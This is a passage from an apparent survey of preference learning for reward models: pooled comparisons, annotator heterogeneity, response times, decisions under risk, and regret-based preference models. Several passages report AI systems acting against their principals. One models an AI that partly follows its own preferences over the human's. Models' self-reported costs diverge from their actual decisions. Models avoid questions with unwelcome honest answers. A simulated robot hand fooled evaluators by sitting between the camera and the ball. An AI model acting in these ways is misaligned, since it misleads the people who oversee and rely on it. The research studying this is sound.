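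A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can give the higher score to the option with lower average utility. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B by 3 units of utility, 40% prefer B to A by 10, and everyone has β = 1. The first group chooses A about 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, of the pooled comparisons. A reward model trained on them gives A the higher score, although B is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units.

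Even that conclusion depends on knowing β. If the second group prefers B by only 1 unit but answers with β = 10, the comparisons are the same as before, and A is better on average by 1.4 units. To average people's utilities, an analyst needs to know who disagrees and how carefully each person answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the pooled model's fitted scores rank the options by their *Borda count* instead of by the average. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points based on their place on each ballot.

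An option's Borda count depends on what else is on the list. Suppose we add a third response, C, to the example:

| Option | Utility for the 60% group | Utility for the 40% group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

A still beats B 57% of the time and C 60% of the time. But B beats C 99% of the time, because both groups prefer B to C. On average, B now wins 71% of its comparisons and A wins 59%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though A still beats B head to head and nobody's opinion of either has changed.

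Adding C produced the ranking with the higher average utility in this case, but that was not guaranteed. When people choose without error, an option's Borda count is the share of options each person likes less than it, averaged over people. Someone who loves their favourite option therefore counts for no more than someone who mildly prefers theirs. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since it might be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

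Pooled comparisons rank options by average utility if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, varying in the same way for every option and independently between them. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking, however many comparisons it has. Suppose people always choose what they prefer. If 60% prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 10, A wins 60% of the time, but B is better on average. If 60% prefer A by 10 units and 40% prefer B by 3, A still wins 60% of the time, and A is better on average.

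*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise proves that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average reward. It studies information about the annotators as a remedy. Full feedback from every type of annotator is enough to find the policy that is best on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the HH-RLHF dataset and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no information about which criterion each annotator used. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of these prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons for 52.4%, and one trained on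 both for 25.1%.

They then trained a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one, with wider ranges where annotators seem to disagree. When they judged responses by the bottom of the range, the harmful response won only 13.4% of the time. The model recognised helpful responses with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both halves. To learn these ranges from pairwise comparisons, they had to assume that the scores of two responses vary independently. That is often false, since someone who dislikes one long response will probably dislike the next one too.

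### Recovering the groups

If pooling loses so much, an analyst might try to identify groups among the annotators. Suppose A and B each win half the time. Everyone might be answering at random, half the annotators might always prefer A and the other half B, or nobody might have a preference but the form requires a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices cannot distinguish these cases.

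Asking the same people twice separates the first case from the second. Two different people will disagree half the time in both cases, but someone with a firm preference will rarely disagree with themselves. In the example where 60% prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 10, two annotators chosen at random disagree 49% of the time, while one annotator asked twice disagrees only 5% of the time, so most of the disagreement is between people. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the difference between these two rates is exactly half of the "persistent disagreement", which is the variance in average answers across people, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Letting annotators abstain reveals the third case.

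The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. Remembering it would make them look more consistent than they are. The calculation also can't show that a lasting disagreement is about values, because an annotator who always answers the opposite of what they prefer disagrees with everyone else as persistently as one with unusual tastes.

Many datasets contain only a few answers from each person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves with a short example that when each person gives only one answer, even infinitely many annotators may not reveal the groups. Suppose half the population has one set of utilities and the other half has its exact negative. If the first half chooses A over B with probability p, the second half does so with probability 1 − p, so every pair splits 50–50 whatever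 p is.

Asking people to choose the best of three options removes this ambiguity. The following figures assume β = 1.

| Population | Result for every pair | Share choosing A, B and C from all three |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50–50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Half have utilities 2, 1, 0 and half have 0, 1, 2 | 50–50 | 38%, 24%, 38% |
| Half have utilities 4, 2, 0 and half have 0, 2, 4 | 50–50 | 44%, 12%, 44% |

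B does badly in the last two rows because it is nobody's favourite. It gets the votes of everyone who dislikes A when A is the only alternative, but most of those votes go to C when C is available.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works much more generally, using a theorem from econometrics. Suppose each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its relevance and style, and the weights differ from person to person. If the responses vary enough in these features and analysts assign them without regard to who is answering, one three-way choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. Two-way comparisons can also reveal a person's weights, but only if that person answers at least as many different questions as there are weights. A realistic reward model has so many weights that few annotators would be willing to answer enough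 questions.

The theorem recovers the distribution of β times the utilities, so scale and sign remain ambiguous. In the second row of the table, the two halves of the population might want opposite things, or everyone might have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with half answering in reverse. Three-way choices show that there are groups, but not whether the groups differ in values or rationality.

In practice, the gains have been modest so far. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each user one question. They sorted the users into groups and trained a language model for each group. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when users made three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% when they made two-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly higher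 with two-way choices, at 65% compared with 63%. Models trained with the users' true personalities as labels reached 71% to 77%.

Three-way choices can also show which preferences go together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a population in which the utilities of different options follow a joint normal distribution, so people who like one option may be more or less likely to like another. The paper proves that best-of-three choices can identify these correlations but two-way comparisons cannot. In the simplest case, every option has the same average utility, and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

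Correlations matter when a single choice has to serve many people. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a survey of sushi preferences to choose a two-item menu. The ordinary model, which ignores correlations, picked fatty tuna and tuna, which both have high average scores. The model trained on three-way choices replaced one of the tunas with sea urchin, which many people dislike but appeals to those who care less for tuna.

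They also tested how well each model predicts a person's choice between two items, given that person's ranking of four others. In one simulation with strong correlations, accuracy rose from 50% with two-way training data to 79% with three-way data. On real ratings of sushi, jokes and films, the three-way model was at most two percentage points more accurate than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and often no more accurate. The researchers attribute this small gain to how much people agree about which items are good.

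Developers sometimes collect this richer information and then discard it. The InstructGPT team, for example, broke its contractors' rankings into pairs before training. Tang and Feng (2025) argue in *Beyond Pairwise* that the lost information may be valuable. They trained two language models directly on choices from larger sets. On two standard benchmarks, these models consistently beat models trained with competitive pairwise methods.

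### Whose preferences a machine follows

A mixture of preferences can also exist within a single decision-maker. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI agent that makes choices on someone's behalf, and asks whether it follows that person's preferences or its own. In his Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the AI picks option x from a menu is

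α × u(x) / (sum of u over the menu) + (1 − α) × v(x) / (sum of v over the menu).

Here u(x) is the strength of x for the human, in Luce's sense, and v(x) is its strength for the AI. The number α is the AI's *compliance*, the probability that it follows the human on any occasion. The AI's *alignment* is how similar v is to u. An AI with very different preferences can look harmless if α is close to 1, but a small drop in compliance could do a lot of damage. If u and v are proportional, compliance makes no difference.

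Suppose the human's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the AI's are 0, 1 and 2, and α = 0.8. The strengths are the exponentials of these utilities. The AI picks A 64% of the time when offered A and B, which is 1.8 times as often as B. When offered all three, it picks A 55% of the time and B 24%, so it picks A 2.2 times as often as B. Adding C lowers B's share more than A's because, when the AI follows its own preferences, it usually picks B over A but prefers C to both.

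This breaks Luce's axiom, since adding C changes the odds of A over B. Suleymanov proved that the AI's choices obey the axiom only if α is 0 or 1, or if u and v are proportional. So if the model is right, a violation means that the AI is partly compliant and has preferences of its own. Pairwise data can't contain such a violation, because only one two-option menu includes both A and B.

If the analyst can also observe the human's choices, a violation is enough to identify α, u and v, apart from the units of u and v. The analyst can try different values of α, each time subtracting α times the human's choice probabilities from the AI's and checking whether the remainder obeys Luce's axiom. In the example, it does only when α = 0.8. This method assumes that the human's choices accurately reflect their preferences, so any mistakes in those choices become part of u.

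An analyst who sees only the AI's choices cannot tell which of u and v belongs to the human. An AI that follows the human's preferences 80% of the time and its own 20% of the time makes the same choices as one with the two sets of preferences swapped and α = 0.2. Suleymanov proved that with at least four options, this is almost always the only ambiguity. The analyst can then measure how far apart the two sets of preferences are without knowing which is the human's. To identify the human's preferences, the analyst has to assume either that the AI complies more than half the time or that it complies less than half the time.

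## Further measurements that help separate values from error

More comparisons cannot show whether an annotator has mild preferences and answers carefully or has strong preferences and answers carelessly, so the analyst has to measure something else. Response time is the easiest to measure, because a computer can record it without asking the annotator anything.

### Response times

People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists have found this in tasks with correct answers, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and in matters of taste, such as favourite colours. A slower answer therefore suggests a smaller gap in utility between the options.

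In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) used this regularity to recover preferences without assuming the shape of the noise distribution. In their model, the utility gap between two options varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. The person picks the option with the higher utility at the time, and picks faster when the gap is larger. They truly prefer the option with the higher average utility.

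An analyst who knows nothing about the shape of this variation can't even tell from choice percentages which option is better. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, and their appetite for risk varies. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but they like the gamble much more on the occasions when they choose it, so its average utility is about 1.05, against 1 for the certain payment. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude that they prefer the certain payment.

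Response times can expose this kind of lopsidedness, because strong preferences produce fast answers even if they are rare. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that A has at least as high an average utility as B if, for every time t,

P(chooses A within t seconds) ≥ P(chooses B within t seconds).

Suppose an annotator chooses A 73 times and B 27 times. If A has more answers than B within every time limit, for example 20 to 5 within two seconds, then the annotator prefers A on average. But if 15 of the B answers and only 5 of the A answers came within two seconds, the analyst can't draw a conclusion from this test, because the annotator may have strongly preferred B on those 15 occasions.

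The test has little downside when the usual assumptions are correct. If the noise is symmetric, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the better option always passes.

Response times can also predict comparisons nobody has made, under the stronger assumption that the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair. Suppose the annotator has compared A with C and B with C, but not A with B. The analyst finds the time within which the annotator chooses B in half of all the B–C comparisons, say four seconds. A choice made in exactly four seconds reflects a momentary lead equal to B's average lead over C. The predicted rate of choosing A over B is then the share of A–C comparisons in which the annotator chooses A within four seconds. The analyst doesn't have to assume a logistic curve, and can check the prediction by asking the annotator to compare A with B.

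None of this rules out an annotator who answers in reverse. In the model, response time depends on how far apart the options are, not on which is better, so someone who always picks the worse option gives the same answers at the same speeds as an honest person with the opposite utilities. The model excludes this case by assuming that people pick the better option. A habit of choosing the shorter response could also produce fast answers when the difference in length is obvious. And annotators comparing two long paragraphs spend much of their time reading, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to separate from decision time.

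### Caution, speed and β

A more specific model shows how times might separate β from the utilities. In the drift-diffusion model, which is standard in psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility gap, and the person answers when the total reaches h in favour of one option or the other. A cautious person has a high h. The model implies that

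log-odds of a over b = 2h × gap

average decision time = (h / gap) × tanh(h × gap),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The choices therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2h.

The 73% preference for A over B could come from a gap of 1 with β = 1 or a gap of 2 with β = 0.5. In the first case h is 0.5 and in the second it is 0.25, so by the second formula the careful annotator, with β = 1, takes four times as long to decide on average. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out that, in general, if we score each choice as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals the gap divided by h. The log-odds give the gap multiplied by h, so the analyst can solve for both the gap and h.

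But the formulas set the noise in the evidence to one unit for everyone. If a person's utilities, h and the standard deviation of the noise all double, their choices and times stay the same, while β halves. The comparison between the careful and careless annotators therefore works only if their evidence is equally noisy.

Even when the scale is a convention, times can greatly reduce the number of answers an analyst needs. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a way of training reward models in which small errors in the estimated response times have little effect on the estimated rewards. Applying their variance formulas to a single repeated comparison gives the number of answers needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1%:

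| How often the annotator picks the better option | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 51,000 | 43,000 |
| 88% | 24,000 | 13,000 |
| 99.3% | 60,000 | 4,100 |
| 99.995% | 2,200,000 | 2,000 |

The annotator in the last row makes so few errors that the choices provide little information about the size of the gap, but still answers faster as the gap grows. When preferences are weak, response times add little information.

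Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. They used an existing reward model as the annotator and simulated its choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. A network trained on both choices and response times estimated the rewards more accurately than one trained on choices alone, and lost less reward when choosing from 10,000 new pairs. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also reports that using response times reduced errors in finding the best option in simulations based on three other datasets. These tests support the statistical argument, but simulated times can't show how closely real annotators follow the model.

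Response times may also help when annotators disagree. In the example where 60% of people prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 10, those who choose B should tend to answer faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this information to estimate average utility without knowing who gave which answer, assuming that each person follows the drift-diffusion model.

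### Decisions under uncertainty

Some decisions have a right answer that the person cannot know in advance. An emergency-room doctor, for example, has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before knowing if the patient is having one. *Inverse decision theory* uses such decisions to infer how the person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when this is possible and how many decisions it takes.

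Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat one who is. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so we can scale them to add up to 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. A doctor who treats patients at 11% risk but not at 9% therefore has a c of about 0.1, and regards a missed heart attack as about nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

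If tests removed all uncertainty, q would be 0 or 1. Every doctor who prefers right decisions to wrong ones would then treat the same patients, whatever the doctor's c. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can recover c from such decisions. The informative cases are those near the doctor's threshold, where doctors with slightly different values would act differently. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 369 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it takes ten times as many decisions. No method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

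The result also covers some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A patient has a 60% risk according to the full records, but only a 5% risk according to those two measurements, and the doctor doesn't treat. An analyst who assumes that the doctor used the full records will conclude that c is above 0.6, while one who knows what the doctor looked at will conclude only that c is above 0.05. Laidlaw and Russell proved that, for a broad class of such restrictions, the analyst can recover c exactly as before, using the risk that the doctor's limited information implies.

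If the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, recovering c requires more decisions and an additional condition. The condition is roughly that if a rule using different information could closely imitate the doctor at the doctor's own threshold, similar rules could also do so at other thresholds. When it holds, the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which the condition fails and c can't be recovered.

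Laidlaw and Russell showed that even unlimited data don't determine c if the analyst knows only that the doctor is nearly optimal, meaning that the doctor's decisions are only slightly worse than the best possible ones. The analyst also has to know something about the form of the doctor's mistakes. This is easier to specify for uncertain cases, because a doctor might plausibly ignore a test result but wouldn't plausibly refuse at random to treat obvious heart attacks.

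The theory also requires the analyst to know the true risks, and the doctor to correctly weigh whatever information they use. A doctor who overestimates every risk may treat a patient at 10% risk because they believe the risk is 20%. The analyst would infer a c of 0.1 when it is really 0.2, and conclude that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment, when the true figure is four.

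### Lotteries and a fixed utility scale

Lotteries avoid some of this difficulty because the researcher states the odds. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) use choices between lotteries to estimate a person's utility for money and the size of their errors together. The person compares the expected utilities of two lotteries, with a random error added to each. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution with scale σ, which gives

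P(W preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)]) / σ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with expected utilities in place of utilities and 1/σ in place of β. Chen and Liu set the utility of receiving nothing to 0 and the utility of the largest amount to 1. They also require utility to rise with money, but more and more slowly.

Suppose the amounts are $0, $50 and $100. A person chooses $50 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing 73% of the time, and over a 90% chance of $100 about 35% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and −0.6. If s and m are the utilities of $50 and $100 divided by σ, then

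s − 0.5m = 1 and s − 0.9m = −0.6.

The solution is m = 4 and s = 3. The utility of $100 is 1 by definition, so 1/σ is 4 and the utility of $50 is 3/4. Chen and Liu's method does the same for many amounts and a finite number of choices. It finds the scaled utilities that make the observed choices most likely, then divides them all by the largest.

These choices determine that $50 is worth three quarters as much as $100, and how large the errors are relative to the value of $100. They don't determine the absolute size of the values or the errors because, as Chen and Liu note, choices alone cannot separate utility from σ. Chen and Liu keep the two separate partly because other kinds of data, such as ratings, might distinguish them.

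Like other conventions about scale, this one matters only when comparing people. If a second person has m = 2 and we set the utility of $100 to 1 for both people, we attribute the whole difference in m to error, although the second person might instead care half as much about $100.

Requiring utility to rise with money also settles the sign by assumption. If someone consistently chose smaller certain payments over larger ones, the method would estimate an infinite σ, which means random choice, because it rules out a preference for less money. The assumption is reasonable for money but has no obvious equivalent for paragraphs of text.

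The estimated utilities also depend on the assumption that errors are equally large for every pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe how economists analysed one set of lottery choices with and without this assumption. Alternatives to expected utility theory fit the choices better than the theory did under the assumption, but none improved on it when the size of the errors could vary.

### Measuring beliefs separately

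Most decisions don't come with stated odds, so an analyst may have to ask what the person believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with language models. They gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer the decision. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

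They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. If p is the stated probability, diagnosing the disease has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false positive, and ruling it out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Deferring has a fixed cost. The researchers assumed that the models follow the Boltzmann rule, with costs as negative utilities. They fixed the amount of noise by convention, so they could estimate only the ratios between the costs.

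The stated beliefs matter because the same decision can reflect different weights on false negatives and false positives. If a model choosing between the two diagnoses picks the disease whenever its stated probability of disease exceeds 20%, it appears to treat a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive. If it acts on a probability half as large as the one it states, it treats a false negative as nine times as bad.

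Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly what costs they used. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, led to the decision the model actually made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when researchers supplied the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
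| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Even so, the self-reports were too poor to rely on for finding out what trade-off a model makes.

The last column gives less support for separating beliefs from values than it appears to, because its fitted costs differ from those in the column before. When given a probability, models deferred less, as though deferring had become more costly. Information that should have affected only their beliefs also changed their apparent values. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve when it was given the true probability. Predictions that assumed only beliefs would change had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they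 let the costs change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't act on the beliefs they stated. Random misreporting is unlikely to be the cause, because shifting the stated probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five separate reports changed them by less than 2%. But neither check would detect a model that consistently states higher probabilities than it acts on.

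### Choices that cost almost nothing

When the annotator is a language model, a researcher can repeat a question in a fresh conversation each time, so the model has no memory of its earlier answers. This makes Koopmans's thought experiment almost feasible.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models thousands of choices between tasks. Each model had to start on the task it picked, so its choice had consequences. One experiment used 900 pairs of questions, and the models chose which question in a pair to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. According to the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

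When choices are easy to collect, some errors are easy to correct. Several models strongly favoured the option in one position, either first or second. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and added a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model, which separates this bias from the scores. This worked because position is easy to vary independently of the task. Other influences are harder to isolate. The researchers used language models to label the questions, and they acknowledge that a feature correlated with a label might drive the choices instead. Models may also choose differently if a question looks like part of a test.

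Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted choice probabilities were further from 50%. Preference strength had a correlation with a general index of capability of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for occupational tasks. More capable models might have larger utility gaps between options, or they might have the same utilities and follow them more reliably, which would mean a higher β. Collecting more choices can't distinguish these explanations, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the product of β and the utility gap.

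A researcher can even change the product directly by adjusting a language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. If a model answers immediately with a single letter and picks A over B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and raises the figure to 88%. Few people would say that the model now values A twice as much. Wang and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 1, so differences in this setting can't explain their results. β may still differ across models, because training can also affect how consistently a model chooses.

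## Systematic errors in what annotators compare

Response times, lotteries and repeated questions help an analyst estimate how noisy an annotator's answers are. They are less useful if the analyst is wrong about what the annotator is comparing. For example, an analyst might assume that annotators comparing two clips of a robot prefer the clip that contains more reward, when they actually prefer the clip in which the robot makes better decisions. Even if the annotators' noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the fitted model matches all their choice rates, the inferred rewards will be wrong.

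### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Since the backflip experiments, most researchers have assumed that people compare clips by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare clips by *regret* instead, which measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available. The regret of one step is

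V(s) − Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the highest expected return the agent could still collect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the highest it could collect after first taking action a. An optimal action has a regret of 0 and any other action has a positive regret. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. Both models use the same logistic noise and differ only in the quantity that goes into the formula.

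Suppose a van in a long corridor gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps to its right. In one clip it moves two steps right, and in another it moves two steps left. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that annotators choose each clip half the time. But each step left has a regret of 2, because the van uses one step to move away from the goal and needs another to undo it. The rightward clip has a regret of 0 and the leftward clip has a regret of 4, so with β = 1 the regret model predicts that annotators choose the rightward clip 98% of the time.

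An analyst who assumes partial return will misread these answers. To explain log-odds of 4, the analyst has to infer that a step right is worth 2 more than a step left, for example 0 and −2, although the true reward for each is −1. With those inferred rewards, the partial return model reproduces every choice rate exactly, because each one is the negative of the step's regret, so no test of fit could reveal the mistake. If someone then moved the goal to the left end of the corridor, the annotator would want the van to turn round, but the inferred rewards would still favour going right.

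### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which kind of comparison would be more informative if people made it reliably. In their test, annotators hypothetically compare every pair of clips of a given length infinitely often. A preference model passes if every reward function that fits the answers has the same optimal policies as the true reward function. This is less demanding than recovering the true reward function, but it is enough for choosing actions in the same task.

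Preferences that follow the regret model provably identify the optimal policies, with or without noise, as long as annotators choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is optimal. The clips that no other clip beats are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and together they show every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that fits the answers must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

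Partial return can fail this test even when annotators make no errors, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which gambles are worth taking. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth -10, and winning is worth either 11 or 9. An annotator who compares outcomes gives the same ranking in both cases, but one who compares decisions favours the risky clip when a win is worth 11, even if the clip shows a loss, and the safe clip when a win is worth 9. Regret comparisons show which gambles are worth taking because they are in effect comparisons of lotteries.

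When annotators compare one-step clips by partial return, their preferences also leave the discount rate unknown. Waiting two steps for a reward of 3 is better than taking a reward of 1 now if the discount rate is 0.9, but worse if it is 0.5. Single-step comparisons can reveal the two rewards, but not the discount rate needed to choose between them. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of preference learning, which train language models, treat each response as a single step.

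The most striking failure occurs in tasks that can end at different times. Comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every reward, and in these tasks the constant can determine what the agent should do. In the earlier van example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes each step's reward from −1 to +1.

| | −1 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Return from reaching the goal in 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
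| Return from wandering for 100 steps | −100 | 100 |
| Best behaviour | Reach the goal as soon as possible | Stay away from the goal |
| Partial return of any three-step clip | −3 | 3 |
| Predicted choice between two such clips | 50–50 | 50–50 |

Comparisons based on partial return are therefore identical for two rewards that make opposite behaviour optimal, but comparisons based on regret differ. Suppose the task stops after 100 steps if the van hasn't reached the goal. When each step has a reward of −1, entering the goal has no regret. When each step has a reward of +1, entering the goal early forfeits all the reward the van could still have collected, so annotators who compare regret prefer clips of it driving away.

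In experiments with tasks of this kind, Knox and colleagues found that partial return performed catastrophically without a workaround, on both simulated and human comparisons. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length.

### An experiment with a delivery van

None of this shows that people actually compare clips by regret. To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. After playing the game, participants each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting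 a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

Everyone had learned the same reward function, so the researchers could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which better predicted the answers. The loss in this table is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the actual answer, on comparisons not used for fitting.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
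|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the answers better, though neither model predicted them very well. People also seemed to look beyond the rewards inside a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

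The researchers then hid the reward function from the learning algorithm and tried to recover it from the comparisons. They scored the resulting behaviour on a scale where 0 is as good as random driving and 1 is optimal, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than random driving.

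A practical drawback of the regret model is that the algorithm has to work out the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers. The model also assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions. The researchers deliberately made optimal driving hard to identify in this game, so the result doesn't depend on perfect judgement, but a grid with six kinds of reward is still far simpler than most tasks for which people want a reward model.

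### Training annotators to fit the model

If annotators don't answer as the model assumes, an analyst can change the model or try to change the annotators. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the latter with the same delivery game. They showed one group the partial return or regret of each clip. They taught a second group to calculate one of these quantities, then had them compare clips from the delivery game or from a new game about a spaceship. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage answers based on partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage answers based on regret. Each version of the first experiment had about 40 participants, and each version of the other two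 had 9 or 10.

| What the researchers did | Intended model | Did the answers fit it better? | Did learning from them work better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the calculation, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it worked worse |
| Taught the calculation, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the calculation, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
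| Taught the calculation, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changed the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Calculating regret and then learning a new game may have tired people, since those who did both reported more trouble concentrating. Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path left the van. The answers moved significantly towards regret, although the question was meant to encourage a different model.

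Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people use their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. This is a reasonable description of the experiments, because the researchers had assigned everyone a reward function and could check what the algorithm recovered against it. Outside the laboratory, there is no known reward function to check against. If an annotator has learned to score chatbot responses in a particular way, they may be expressing the same values more clearly or may have adopted the trainer's values, and the comparisons could look the same in either case. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they thought it should have.

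Training backfired in one case. People who had learned to calculate partial return gave answers that matched the partial return model much better, but the algorithm learned worse behaviour from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the identification problems of partial return, which limit what an algorithm can learn even from answers that fit the model perfectly. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that training has succeeded.

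Training is easier to defend when it makes clear which question people are answering. Someone can think that winning a lottery is better than losing it and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision. An analyst who knows which judgement each answer expresses can learn more about the person's values from both kinds of answer than from either alone.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

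An annotator who judges exactly what the analyst intends may still be wrong about the facts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and gave it good marks.

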